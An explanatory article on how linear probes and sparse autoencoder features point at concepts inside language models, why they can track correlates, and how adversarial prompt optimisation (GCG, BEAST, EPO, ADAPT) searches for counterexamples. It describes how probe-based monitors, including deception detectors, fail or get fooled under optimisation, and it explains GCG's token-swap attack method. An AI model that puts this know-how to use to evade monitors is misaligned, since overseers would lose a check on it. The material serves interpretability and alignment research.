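# Adversarial search for inputs where a concept probe and the intended concept disagree

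## Pointing at a concept inside a trained model

A concept probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as whether a statement is true, from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers build probes to study what networks represent, and developers use them to monitor systems in operation. Some proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, would use the concept that a probe finds as the system's goal, or as the standard by which people judge its behaviour.

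All of these uses require the probe to detect the concept its builders intended in every case, not only in their training examples. A probe can instead detect a correlate, which is a different property that accompanied the intended concept in those examples. One way to check is adversarial search, in which an investigator deliberately looks for inputs where the probe and the intended concept disagree. Each such input is a counterexample.

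### Activations and linear probes

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. The list at one layer for a given input x is the activation h(x), which has several thousand entries in a large language model. This activation is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction in that space is a particular weighted combination of the entries. Language models compute one such vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), so anyone building a probe must also choose which token's vector to use, often the last.

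A linear probe turns the activation into a single score:

s(x) = w·h(x) + b

Here w is a list of weights, one per entry of the activation. The product w·h(x) multiplies each weight by the matching entry and adds the results, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction w. The constant b sets the threshold, so a positive score means "present" and a negative one means "absent".

To find w and b, the builder collects labelled inputs, such as a few thousand statements marked true or false, runs each through the network, which stays fixed, and records the activations. A common fitting method is logistic regression, which converts the score s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and adjusts w and b until the examples labelled "present" get high probabilities and the others get low ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. A cruder method sets w to the average activation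 of the "present" examples minus the average of the "absent" ones. With either method, the builder then measures accuracy on held-out examples, which come from the same collection but were not used for fitting.

The probe is kept simple because a more powerful classifier can construct the concept from information that the network never combined itself, and its success then reflects the classifier more than the network. For example, researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves played so far, then tried to read the state of the board from its activations. Only non-linear probes could recover whether each square was empty, black or white. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, later found that the network tracked the board relative to the player about to move, so linear probes did work with the labels "empty", "mine" (belonging to that player)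 and "theirs".

Suppose someone had fitted a linear probe for "black" using only positions with Black to move. In those positions the black discs are exactly the mover's discs, so a probe that detects "mine" would look excellent on both the training positions and held-out positions with Black to move. But on White's turns it would label the white discs black.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe can only find a concept that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to take in an activation h, convert it into a much longer list of unit values f, and rebuild the activation from that list. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a charge for activity:

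‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σfᵢ

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, the fᵢ are the unit values (none of them negative) and λ sets how heavily activity counts. Because of that charge, only a few units are active for any one input. Each unit contributes its own fixed direction to the rebuilt activation, and that direction is a sparse autoencoder feature. Researchers name it afterwards, usually by reading the inputs on which the unit is most active and looking for what they have in common.

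The name given to a unit is therefore a guess from a sample. A unit that is most active on passages about lying might respond to lying, accusations, or courtroom scenes, and the top examples may fit all three. A probe is trained on labels, while a unit is labeled after it is found, but either may track something that only correlates with the labeled concept. The early results were still striking. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a feature that represented "God" in a deliberately small network of 512 neurons, and the money and enthusiasm that followed. According to the essay, the clarity had gone by 2024 and 2025, and researchers were confused again.

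### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Pointing at a concept inside a network only makes sense if the network contains that concept. The best-known argument that it will comes from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Wentworth points out that a gear consists of an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. For a gas in a sealed box, the total energy, number of particles and volume are enough, because chaos wipes out all other information about the particles' positions and speeds. He calls such low-dimensional summaries abstractions. A natural abstraction is one that many different learners would form because the world has that structure.

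He splits the hypothesis into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same summaries.

The claims can fail separately. Two networks might converge on shared concepts that no human has, or people might care about things that no compact summary captures. Alignment depends heavily on the second claim, since Wentworth takes the concepts to be the ones human values are about, such as trees, cars and other people. That is weaker than the claim that human values themselves form a natural abstraction. A network could have a good concept of a person without having one that matches what people would want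 done for a person.

Convergence now has some mathematics behind it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different hidden variables, which the paper calls latents. When can Alice be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be? The answer has two conditions:

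- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything the two have in common. (The paper assumes this of Bob's latent too.)
- Redundancy: either observable alone is enough to determine Λ. In the approximate version, the uncertainty that remains about Λ after seeing one of them, H(Λ|Xᵢ), is at most a small ε.

Temperature satisfies both conditions for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. The temperature can be determined from either chunk, and given the temperature, the chunks' microscopic details are independent. In general, Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, so it contains all the information they share. Alice's latent consists entirely of information that both observables carry, so Bob's latent determines hers. In this set-up, no condition looser than redundancy would guarantee this, because Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent,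 and Alice's latent is a function of each only if it is redundant.

The theorem is of limited use for probes. It proves that some function maps Bob's variables to Alice's, but not that the function is linear, and it gives no method for finding it. It also requires that the agents make the same predictions, and a network trained on data about only part of the world may not agree with people about the rest. In addition, some sets of observables have no natural latents.

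Wentworth and Lorell cite several pieces of evidence that concepts converge in practice. They argue that babies must have done most of the sorting into concepts before learning words, because they learn new words from a handful of examples. They also cite the human-interpretable structure that researchers find in neural networks, and the success of merging parts of different networks. This is decent evidence that overlap is common, but a probe targets a particular concept, and the evidence doesn't show that any particular concept is shared.

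There are also reasons to expect some of a model's concepts to diverge from human ones. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on the University of Chicago's existential-risk website, argues that this depends on the type of concept. Divergence is unlikely for perceptual concepts, such as dogs or chairs, once a system has learned to pick out the right things, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. The essay predicts divergence for theoretical concepts in physics and mathematics, because people themselves keep replacing these with more useful ones. Specialised concepts, like the pawn in chess, exist only because somebody had a purpose for them, so different learners have less reason to share them. The essay does not place honesty, consent or a user's intention in any of these groups, though they are closer to what an alignment researcher would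 want to point at.

### Retargeting the search

If the hypothesis holds, it suggests a direct way to align an AI system, which Wentworth described in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". "Search" here means the model's planning process, the part that looks for ways to reach a goal, not adversarial search for counterexamples. The proposal is to find the model's internal concept for whatever people want it to aim at, find its planning process, and rewire that process to take the concept as its goal.

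The proposal assumes that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, strong enough that the model ends up with a concept for a usable target, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction). It also assumes that training produces a general-purpose planning process that accepts different goals as inputs, much as a route planner accepts any destination. Wentworth acknowledges that either assumption could fail. He also expects the first step to be less a matter of finding a single ready-made concept than of expressing the target in terms of the model's internal concepts, and he guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express that way than "human values".

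Commenters on the post criticised the second assumption most sharply. One argued that search takes a lot of computation compared with rules of thumb. A model might choose the best of ten plans, or of a million, but most of the intelligence would lie in which plans it generated, and a new goal wouldn't change that part. Another argued that the chess engine Stockfish's shortcuts all serve winning, so someone who wanted it to maximise its number of pawns would have to discard most of those shortcuts. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. For example, straight-line distance helps in a maze wherever the exit is. The question remains open, and for large trained models it is empirical.

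Wentworth's latest yearly statement of strategy, *The Plan* (2025), still ends with looking through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and retargeting the search toward it.

### Where the check enters

Even if both assumptions hold and the right concept exists inside the model, the first step is to locate it, and this is where probes are used. The obvious tools are a probe fitted to labelled examples and a sparse autoencoder feature whose name seems to match the concept. Either can pick out a closely related concept instead. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* already listed how to check efficiently whether a system has learned a given abstraction as one of the problems to solve.

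A small calculation shows why accuracy figures do not settle the matter. Imagine a network that encodes the intended concept along one direction, u, and a correlate along another, v, at right angles to it:

h = p·c·u + q·k·v

Here c is +1 when the intended concept is present and −1 when it is absent, k does the same for the correlate, and p and q are how strongly the network encodes each. In the training examples the two always go together, so c = k. A probe that reads only u, only v, or any mixture of the two with positive weights therefore classifies every example correctly. Held-out examples of the same kind also have c = k, so adding more of them would not distinguish these probes.

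The fitting method breaks the tie without regard to which concept was intended. With a penalty on large weights, w comes out along pu + qv, and the score is p²c + q²k up to a constant factor. If p = 1 and q = 2, every training example scores +5 or −5, so the probe looks perfect on the training data. But an input with the correlate and without the intended concept scores −1 + 4 = +3, a false positive, and an input with the concept and without the correlate scores 1 − 4 = −3, a false negative. The probe has mostly learned whichever property the network encodes more strongly.

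A monitor on ordinary traffic may go for months without encountering such an input. An optimiser, meaning any process that selects actions or inputs for a high score, is more likely to reach one because nothing keeps it near the training examples. In the calculation above, switching the correlate on raises the score by 8 and switching the intended concept on raises it by 2, so a process that selects for a high score and can change only one of them will change the correlate. If the network can also encode either property more strongly than it did in training, the score has no ceiling. The highest scores then lie off-distribution, among inputs unlike any that the builder tested, and a planning process aimed at the probe's direction would search there.

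Wentworth's own warning about retargeting applies here. He writes that if a superintelligence is aimed at "not-quite-the-right-target", it is "game over". *The pointer resolution problem* (2024) raises a harder possibility, that the model may have a concept that corresponds to what people care about, but a very fuzzy one. A probe could then point at the right place in the network and still give wrong or arbitrary answers in the cases that an optimiser would reach.

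Someone who wants to use a probe's concept as a goal therefore needs test cases in which c and k differ before the optimiser finds its own. These cases are easy to write down in the calculation because the correlate is known. In a real network, nobody has a list of the correlates, so the investigator has to search for them.

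## What it means for a probe and a concept to disagree

### The two search problems

A probe can disagree with its intended concept in two ways, and each defines a search problem. Let s(x) be the probe's score on an input x, and let C(x) be +1 when the concept is present in x and −1 when it is absent.

- False-positive search: find an x with s(x) > 0 and C(x) = −1. A harder version asks for the highest score that any such x can reach.
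- False-negative search: find an x with s(x) < 0 and C(x) = +1. The harder version asks for the lowest score.

Whether to prioritize the search for false positives or false negatives depends on how the probe is used. False positives are the main danger when a planning process uses the probe's direction as its target. In deception monitoring, the more serious error is a lie that the probe fails to detect.

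Computing s(x) takes one run of the network and one weighted sum. Nobody can compute C(x), because it stands for what the builders mean by the concept, including in cases they have never thought about. Every search therefore needs a judge, whose answer J(x) stands in for C(x). The judge might be a person, a rule that fixes the answer when the investigator writes the test case, or another model. A search finds inputs where s and J disagree. Such an input is a counterexample only if the judge is right about it, and no search can find an input on which the probe and the judge make the same mistake.

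The builders also have to decide whether a "truth" probe should detect what is true or what the model believes is true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A map is enough to label this statement false, but not to tell whether the model believes it. The model may hold it to be neither true nor false, as can happen with statements about things absent from its training data. If the probe fires on a false statement that the model believes, that is an error only if the probe was meant to detect truth rather than belief.

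In role-play, whether a statement is a lie also depends on whose beliefs the definition uses. A model playing a flat-earther may assert that the Earth is flat, which matches the character's beliefs but contradicts those the model expresses as an ordinary assistant. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a lie because it defines lying by the ordinary assistant's beliefs. Under a definition based on the character's beliefs, a probe that flagged the statement would be wrong.

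### A worked example: truth and likelihood

Suppose a network's activations have only two entries, t and l. The entry t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The entry l is +1 if the model assigns the statement's text a high probability and −1 if it assigns a low one. In real training data the two often match because, as von Klinski and colleagues explain, developers train models to be honest, which makes true statements more probable than false ones. In this example, t = l for every training statement.

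Now take all the probes with weights w = (a, 1 − a), where a lies between 0 and 1:

s = a·t + (1 − a)·l

The probe depends only on truth when a = 1 and only on likelihood when a = 0. On the training data l = t, so s = a·t + (1 − a)·t = t for every a. As in the earlier calculation with a concept and a correlate, no example where l = t distinguishes these probes.

A true but unlikely statement, such as an accurate report of a freak accident, has the activation (1, −1). Its score is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, which does depend on a. A false but likely statement, such as a popular myth, gets the opposite score.

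| a | What the probe reads | True but unlikely (1, −1) | False but likely (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truth only | +1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | Both equally | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Mostly likelihood | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| 0 | Likelihood only | −1 | +1 |

The probe with a = 0.3 produces a false negative on the freak accident and a false positive on the myth. With a = 0.5, both statements fall exactly on the boundary, so a little noise could change the answer. One can calculate the value of a from a single score on either type of statement, but not from any number of scores on statements with t = l. One could also read a from the weights here, but only because the example states which entry is truth and which is likelihood.

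The value a = 0.5 gives the maximum-margin probe, the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. That distance is 1/√(a² + (1 − a)²), which is 1 for a = 1, about 1.10 for a = 0.9 and about 1.41 for a = 0.5. A fitting method that selects for wide margins will therefore move away from the pure truth probe, even though that probe already makes no errors.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove a general version of this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They assume, in the probe's favour, that the network stores the concept and the correlate in separate entries and that the concept's entries alone separate the data perfectly. They start with a clean probe, which uses only the concept. If the correlate also correctly separates the training examples closest to this probe's boundary, giving the correlate a small weight moves those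 examples further from the boundary. The other examples were already further away, so a small enough weight does not make any of them the new closest. The margin therefore grows, so the clean probe was not the maximum-margin probe. The correlation only has to hold for the examples nearest the boundary, not the whole dataset. The result also matters for ordinary probes, since logistic regression on separable data tends towards the maximum-margin probe if trained for long enough.

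One counterexample can repair the probe in the two-entry case. If the builder adds a statement with activation (1, −1) to the training data and labels it true, the maximum-margin probe becomes a = 1. But real activations have thousands of entries. If some third property matched truth in every example, including the new one, the fitted probe could still depend partly on that property.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the same ambiguity in real language models and named it "perfect aliasing", meaning that two candidate labels agree on every example used for fitting. In the experiments, a prompt told the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker then asked for it. The model had to give the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. With allies, the true bit always equals the prescribed answer, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" fitted on ally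 conversations are the same probe.

In rival conversations, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are opposites. Jayabahu scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Because the labels are opposites, a probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer always add up to exactly 1 on rival conversations. A probe that gets 0.1 as a truth detector gets 0.9 as a detector of the prescribed answer, and ally conversations cannot show which of the two it detects. In one test, two probes that were both perfect on held-out ally conversations got 0.986 and 0.080 for truth on the same rival conversations. Adding rival conversations with truth labels to the fitting data rules out the prescribed answer, but Jayabahu notes that it does not single out a unique direction.

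### What a finite set of labels leaves open

The problem affects learned classifiers in general, not just linear probes. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general argument in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories* (Read the Sequences). A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept sorts each image into "yes" or "no", so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining concepts, so a million labels reduce the exponent, 2^65,536, by only a million. How the learner classifies a new image therefore depends on its inductive bias, its built-in preference among the concepts that fit the labels.

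Yudkowsky was replying to Bill Hibbard, who had proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that more intelligent machines then take the result as their basic values. Suppose the training images show smiles, frowns, cats and boats. They fit both a concept that counts a microscopic smiley face built from molecules as a smile and one that doesn't. Hibbard had answered that such things would not fool a superintelligence's recognition system. Yudkowsky objected that any system can tell a molecular smiley from a human face, but the training images don't determine whether the smiley counts as a smile. People know the answer because they know what they want the concept for.

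The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a small, concrete example in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). In his toy data, images of smiling people have the word "happy" written on them, and images of people who aren't smiling have "sad". A classifier can label all of these correctly using either the face or the word. An image of a smiling person marked "sad" would show which one it uses.

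The counting argument shows that labels alone don't determine the concept, but it doesn't show that a learner will learn a bad one. Some later readers of the essay object that large neural networks have biases that match human categories quite well, and that a current language model, when asked, will not call molecular smileys a good outcome. This is a fair reply about what large models can learn, but it is less reassuring about probes. A probe is a separate, much smaller learner with its own bias, often trained on only a few thousand examples. In the truth-and-likelihood example, the maximum-margin probe gives half its weight to likelihood even though the network represents truth perfectly.

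### Choosing the query that separates two concepts

Yudkowsky uses a number game to show what can be done about this in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on alignment. Someone has a concept in mind and answers questions about it. The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to the concept, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. The page lists four concepts that fit these answers. Three further queries would distinguish them:

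| Concept | 7 | 9 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | yes | no |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | no | no |

To find out whether the person means "odd" or "prime", we can ask about 9, which is odd but not prime. Asking about 7 wouldn't help, because it is both. The true but unlikely statement in the earlier example separates two concepts in the same way.

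*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes active learning, in which the learner keeps all hypotheses that fit the labels so far and requests labels from a person for cases where those hypotheses disagree. In a stricter framework, KWIK ("Knows What It Knows"), the learner gives an answer only if the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it outputs "don't know", and a person supplies the label. Under certain conditions, a KWIK learner makes no critical errors and outputs "don't know" only a limited number of times.

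In the truth-and-likelihood example, a KWIK learner would classify every statement with t = l and output "don't know" for the freak accident, whose score could be anything from −1 to +1. But the guarantee holds only if the set of hypotheses includes the correct one from the start. The efficient algorithms Taylor and colleagues knew of also covered only simple sets, such as linear hypotheses in few dimensions. A probe on a large language model is linear, but the model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and the probe's builders don't know in advance that any linear probe matches the concept.

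The inputs a classifier is least sure of may not be the ones that separate the concept it learned from the intended concept. In an old and possibly invented story, the US Army trained a network to spot tanks in photographs, but the network learned to detect the weather because the photographers had taken the tank pictures on sunny days and the others on cloudy ones. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* considers what would happen if a user labeled the images this network was least sure of. These might be random pixels at medium brightness. The user would label each one "not a tank", and the network would learn to classify only very bright pictures as tanks. The labels would make the brightness boundary more precise without testing whether brightness was the right concept.

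A search that only looks for inputs with s(x) close to zero can go wrong in the same way, because inputs on which the probe and the intended concept disagree may lie far from the probe's boundary.

### Conservative concepts

Asking works only if someone thinks of the right question, and Yudkowsky's proposal is meant to help when nobody does. He wants the learner to find a concept that is simple and includes as few things as possible. In the number game, "odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative than "all odd numbers", and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative still. The list of four numbers is the narrowest, but it isn't simple, and it excludes every new instance.

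His main illustration is the burrito problem. A person shows an AI system five burritos and five other things, and wants it to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest concept that separates the examples may not exclude poison, because none of the negative examples was a poisoned burrito. The person could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example. The system might then learn to avoid botulinum but still use ricin, and after an example with ricin it might still use radioactive iodine. A conservative concept would stay close to the five good burritos, which contain no poison, so the person wouldn't need to think of each poison in advance.

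The smiling faces example works the same way. Under the simplest concept, the best way to produce many smiles is to make them tiny, since the same matter yields far more molecular smileys than human faces. A simple and conservative concept might cover only smiles on actual humans who are experiencing pleasure. Yudkowsky considers that result closer to the intended goal, but not a solution. Even a conservative system might produce its smiles by giving people heroin.

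Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what a reasonable conservative concept would be, or whether the idea picks out a natural kind. They discuss a system that learns the concept "screwdriver" from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and should then make a fairly average screwdriver and not an extremely small one. They suggest that the conservative concept could consist of the instances that are unambiguously positive. In the number game, which instances these are depends on the hypotheses that the learner considers. If one hypothesis is that the concept contains only the listed numbers, then only 3, 5, 13 and 19 are unambiguous. If the learner rejects that hypothesis as too complicated, then 7, 11 and 17 become unambiguous as well.

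Conservative probes also produce false negatives. In the truth-and-likelihood example, setting the constant b to −0.5 in the probe with a = 0.5 makes it fire only on statements that are both true and likely. This removes every false positive, but the probe now misses every true statement that is unlikely. A comment under the LessWrong post *implications of automated ontology identification* explains why some false negatives are unavoidable. Two situations can have the same labels on all the easy cases but different right answers for a new case x. A method that must never produce a false positive has to classify x as negative in both situations, which is wrong in one of them. Someone who wants a goal may accept this, but someone who monitors for deception would do better to be conservative about what counts as honest.

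### A boundary over causes

Two burritos can look identical on camera when only one is poisonous, so Yudkowsky wants the learner to draw its boundary around the causes of its sense data rather than the data itself. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* points out that if "strawberry" is a concept about pixels, a system can satisfy it by holding a picture in front of its own webcam. The system needs a real strawberry to satisfy a concept about what caused the pixels.

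Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, traces the causes of a label from a strawberry on a pedestal to a person who sees it, classifies it and presses a button, which records the label. The intended concept is the strawberry, but "whatever makes this person think of a strawberry" and "whatever makes the button go down" fit the labels as well, and sometimes better. If the person accidentally presses the button when a scarf is on the pedestal, only a concept that includes the button can account for that label.

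Further testing may not help. A realistic plastic strawberry would distinguish "strawberry" from "what the person takes for a strawberry", but if it fools the person, she presses the button and the test supports the wrong concept. An adversarial search has the same weakness because it relies on a judge. If a probe has learned to detect what would convince the judge, then s and J agree on every input and the search will find nothing. Exposing such a probe requires a judge with better information than the people who supplied the labels, such as one who knows that the strawberry is plastic because he put it there.

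### Loopholes, and Christiano's objection

Yudkowsky doubts that conservatism would remain safe under a powerful optimiser. A process that searches everything inside a conservative concept's boundary for the best instance by some other standard, such as cheapness, may find a dangerous one. He thinks the central idea might be simple enough to have no loopholes, but he doesn't assume so. As a precaution, he suggests that the system report unusual instances and planned steps to a person before it acts, which depends on the person noticing what is wrong. He also suggests treating an object as unusual if it is the only conservative instance with the special property that the optimiser selects for. He notes that this could go wrong in odd ways, because anything a system plans has the special property of having been planned.

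Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned in the page's comments whether conservative concepts need separate work. He first suggested that the system keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, instead of whatever is most burrito-like (Christiano, 2016). In the number game, with equal probability on the four concepts, 7 has a 75% chance of belonging, 9 has 50% and 23 has 25%. The system would stay near the examples without a rule requiring it.

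Yudkowsky replied that the two ideas might not be equivalent. If the good examples were fresh burritos and the bad examples were stale ones, a system that maximises the probability might push freshness far beyond anything in the examples. It might also learn how people classify burritos and then build a strange object whose appearance makes them certain it is a burrito.

Christiano (2016) distinguished two hopes that are easy to confuse. One is that a system will see some burritos and extend the concept to new cases as people intended. The other defines "burrito" as whatever a certain identification procedure would accept, given enough time, where people can actually run that procedure. He felt hopeless about the first, but thought the second would mostly remove the problem of conservatism. If a concept like "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a system rewarded for passing the procedure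 already has an incentive to learn the concept and stay within it.

Yudkowsky answered that generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed much easier than defining an ideal test, which would have to detect every poison that people could discover with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a rating machine that nobody could tamper with and that would detect even poisons its builders didn't know about.

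Christiano thought the answer depended on how powerful the judge has to be. If it must be extremely powerful, he agreed that it would be hard to build. If it only needs to be somewhat more powerful than the system that makes the burritos, the prospects are better, because the judge can check a small random sample. If it checks 1% of the burritos, it can use fifty times the resources on each one that the producer did, and checking still takes only half the resources of production. He thought the second case was probably the real one. He didn't think asking the judge for a verdict would be enough, though, and he called finding a strategy that lets the judge win the biggest open problem for his approach.

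An adversarial search has to use a judge, which is a procedure that someone can run. With more time and money, the search can compare the probe with that judge more thoroughly, but this doesn't show how well the judge matches the intended concept.

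## Optimising an input to excite a probe

Feature visualisation can construct the high-scoring inputs needed in a search for false positives. It starts from an input, often a random one, and changes it step by step to raise its score along a chosen direction, which can belong to a neuron, a sparse autoencoder feature or a probe. Researchers developed the technique to find out what a direction responds to, so it must be extended before it can be used to find disagreements between a probe and the intended concept.

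### From images to text

Feature visualisation began with image models. An image is a grid of numbers, so a computer can calculate the gradient of the score, which is how fast the score would rise as each pixel got brighter. The computer then adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction of the gradient and repeats the process. Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka published early results in 2015.

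The method needs modification to produce recognisable pictures. *SALVE* (2025), which applies it to sparse autoencoder features, penalises large pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also randomly transforms the image before each step, which discourages fine-grained noise that raises the score without showing anything recognisable.

The usual alternative is a dataset search, which runs a large corpus through the network and keeps the inputs with the highest scores. One pass can cover thousands of features, but it takes a lot of compute to study a single probe this way, and the search can only return inputs that the corpus contains. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) adds that the search can't separate properties that occur together in the corpus, and gives this as one reason to construct inputs instead.

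Text is harder to optimise than images because tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can. Trying every prompt is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 ten-token prompts. Some researchers have optimised the vectors that represent tokens inside the model and then replaced each result with the nearest real token, but this replacement can greatly reduce the probe's score.

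### Token swaps and beam search

The most widely used solution is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 for attacks on chat models. It changes one token at a time and uses the gradient only to choose which changes to try.

A language model looks up each token in a table of vectors. This is equivalent to multiplying the table by a list that has a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token. If we pretend that these ones and zeros can vary continuously, we can calculate a gradient for each of them. The result is an estimate, for every position in the prompt and every token in the vocabulary, of how the score would change if that token stood there. GCG then repeats these steps:

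1. For each position, make a shortlist of the tokens with the best estimates, for example the top 512.
2. Create a few dozen new prompts, each with one token swapped for a random choice from the shortlist.
3. Run all of them through the model and keep the one with the highest actual score.

The estimate is rough because swapping a token is a large change and a gradient is only reliable for small ones. Cardoso and colleagues found that, among the swaps that raised the score, tokens low on the shortlist appeared almost as often as tokens near the top. The largest improvements came disproportionately from the top, so the gradient is useful, but GCG also misses many good swaps.

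Beam search does not use gradients. BEAST, which Sadasivan and colleagues published in 2024, uses beam search to build a prompt from left to right. The version that Cardoso and colleagues tested keeps 128 prompts at each step and makes 32 extensions of each prompt, each adding one token sampled from the language model's predictions. It scores all 4,096 results and keeps the best 128. BEAST can only add tokens at the end, and in these tests the score came from the last token. For a feature that responds only to one word, it would tend to repeat that word instead of improving the words before it.

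### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

GCG usually produces gibberish, a mixture of languages, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore added a term for fluency. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for the prompt x that maximises

s(x) − λ·H(x), where H(x) = −(1/n)·Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

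Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. H is the mean cross-entropy, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. In the Pile, a large text corpus, 12-token passages have an average H of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so Thompson and colleagues treat anything below about 6 as ordinary text.

The weight λ sets how much activation the search will give up for fluency. One of their prompts is half gibberish, with an activation of 10.16 and an H of 8.16. Another prompt for the same neuron is an ordinary phrase ending in "so for example", with an activation of 7.34 and an H of 3.48. The search ranks prompts by activation minus λH, so the gibberish scores higher at λ = 0.1 (9.34 against 6.99) and the ordinary phrase scores higher at λ = 1 (3.86 against 2.00).

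Nobody knows the best λ in advance, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps one prompt for each. In every round it makes 32 variants of each prompt with GCG-style swaps, then selects the best of all 256 variants for each λ. The output is a range of prompts, from fluent ones with moderate scores to strange ones with very high scores.

The neuron in this example, from the open language model Pythia-12B, activates above about 5 almost only on phrases that introduce examples. Optimising with EPO showed that it also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo", to misspellings such as "exmaple", and to prompts that combine several such phrases. A dataset search would be unlikely to find the last kind. Someone who labelled this neuron "introduces an example" would have to decide whether misspelled or combined phrases still fit the label.

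Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on this neuron, starting from different random prompts, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A single run can therefore badly underestimate how strongly the neuron can respond.

They also tested random directions in activation space, which, like probes, are not chosen to match a unit of the network. Without a limit on H, EPO found prompts that lay further along these directions than anything in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted only prompts with H below 6, the best passages from the Pile lay slightly further along them than EPO's prompts. For a probe used only on ordinary text, scanning a large corpus may therefore work as well as optimisation.

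### ADAPT and the value of fluency

ADAPT, by Cardoso and colleagues, combines the earlier methods. It starts with a beam search that can also insert tokens in the middle of the prompt, so it doesn't depend on a random starting prompt. It then alternates between GCG swaps and swaps sampled from the model's predictions. It keeps prompts in three separate groups so that minor variations of one early success don't crowd out other prompts, and it applies a fluency penalty mostly in the later rounds.

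ADAPT was tested on 486 sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with 81 features from each of six layers. It reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, than BEAST on 84.0% and than EPO on 78.6%. Among the older methods, GCG did better in the early layers and BEAST in the last ones, which helps explain why combining methods works well.

Cardoso and colleagues also found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of the features. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found that EPO beat GCG 92.4% of the time on 205 features. However, they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the range they observed in human writing, which excludes most of GCG's output. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations. They also let GCG optimise six prompts independently, whereas EPO's prompts tend to become variations of one another.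 Which method is better depends on whether the prompt has to be readable text.

To test whether fluency helps people understand what a feature responds to, three raters, one of whom co-wrote the ADAPT paper, judged prompts for 60 features, most of them difficult. After seeing an explanation of each feature and its top dataset examples, they rated from 1 to 5 how clearly each prompt showed the same pattern. ADAPT's prompts got significantly higher ratings than GCG's. Adding a fluency penalty with λ = 1 to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. For plain GCG, ratings rose with activation (a correlation of 0.645), and prompts that activated a feature more strongly than the best dataset example nearly always showed the pattern clearly, even though the text was gibberish.

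The penalty did not help the search either. On 50 difficult features, larger penalties led to lower activations, which is evidence against the idea that a penalty steers GCG away from dead ends. This experiment tested a constant penalty on GCG, so it doesn't show whether ADAPT's late penalty is useful.

In another test, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting prompt. The median range of the final activations was 20% of the highest activation in the dataset, because different random swaps led to different local optima. Starting from model-written text gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of cases. The result of one run is therefore not a reliable estimate of the highest score a probe can give, and an investigator should use many runs and several starting points.

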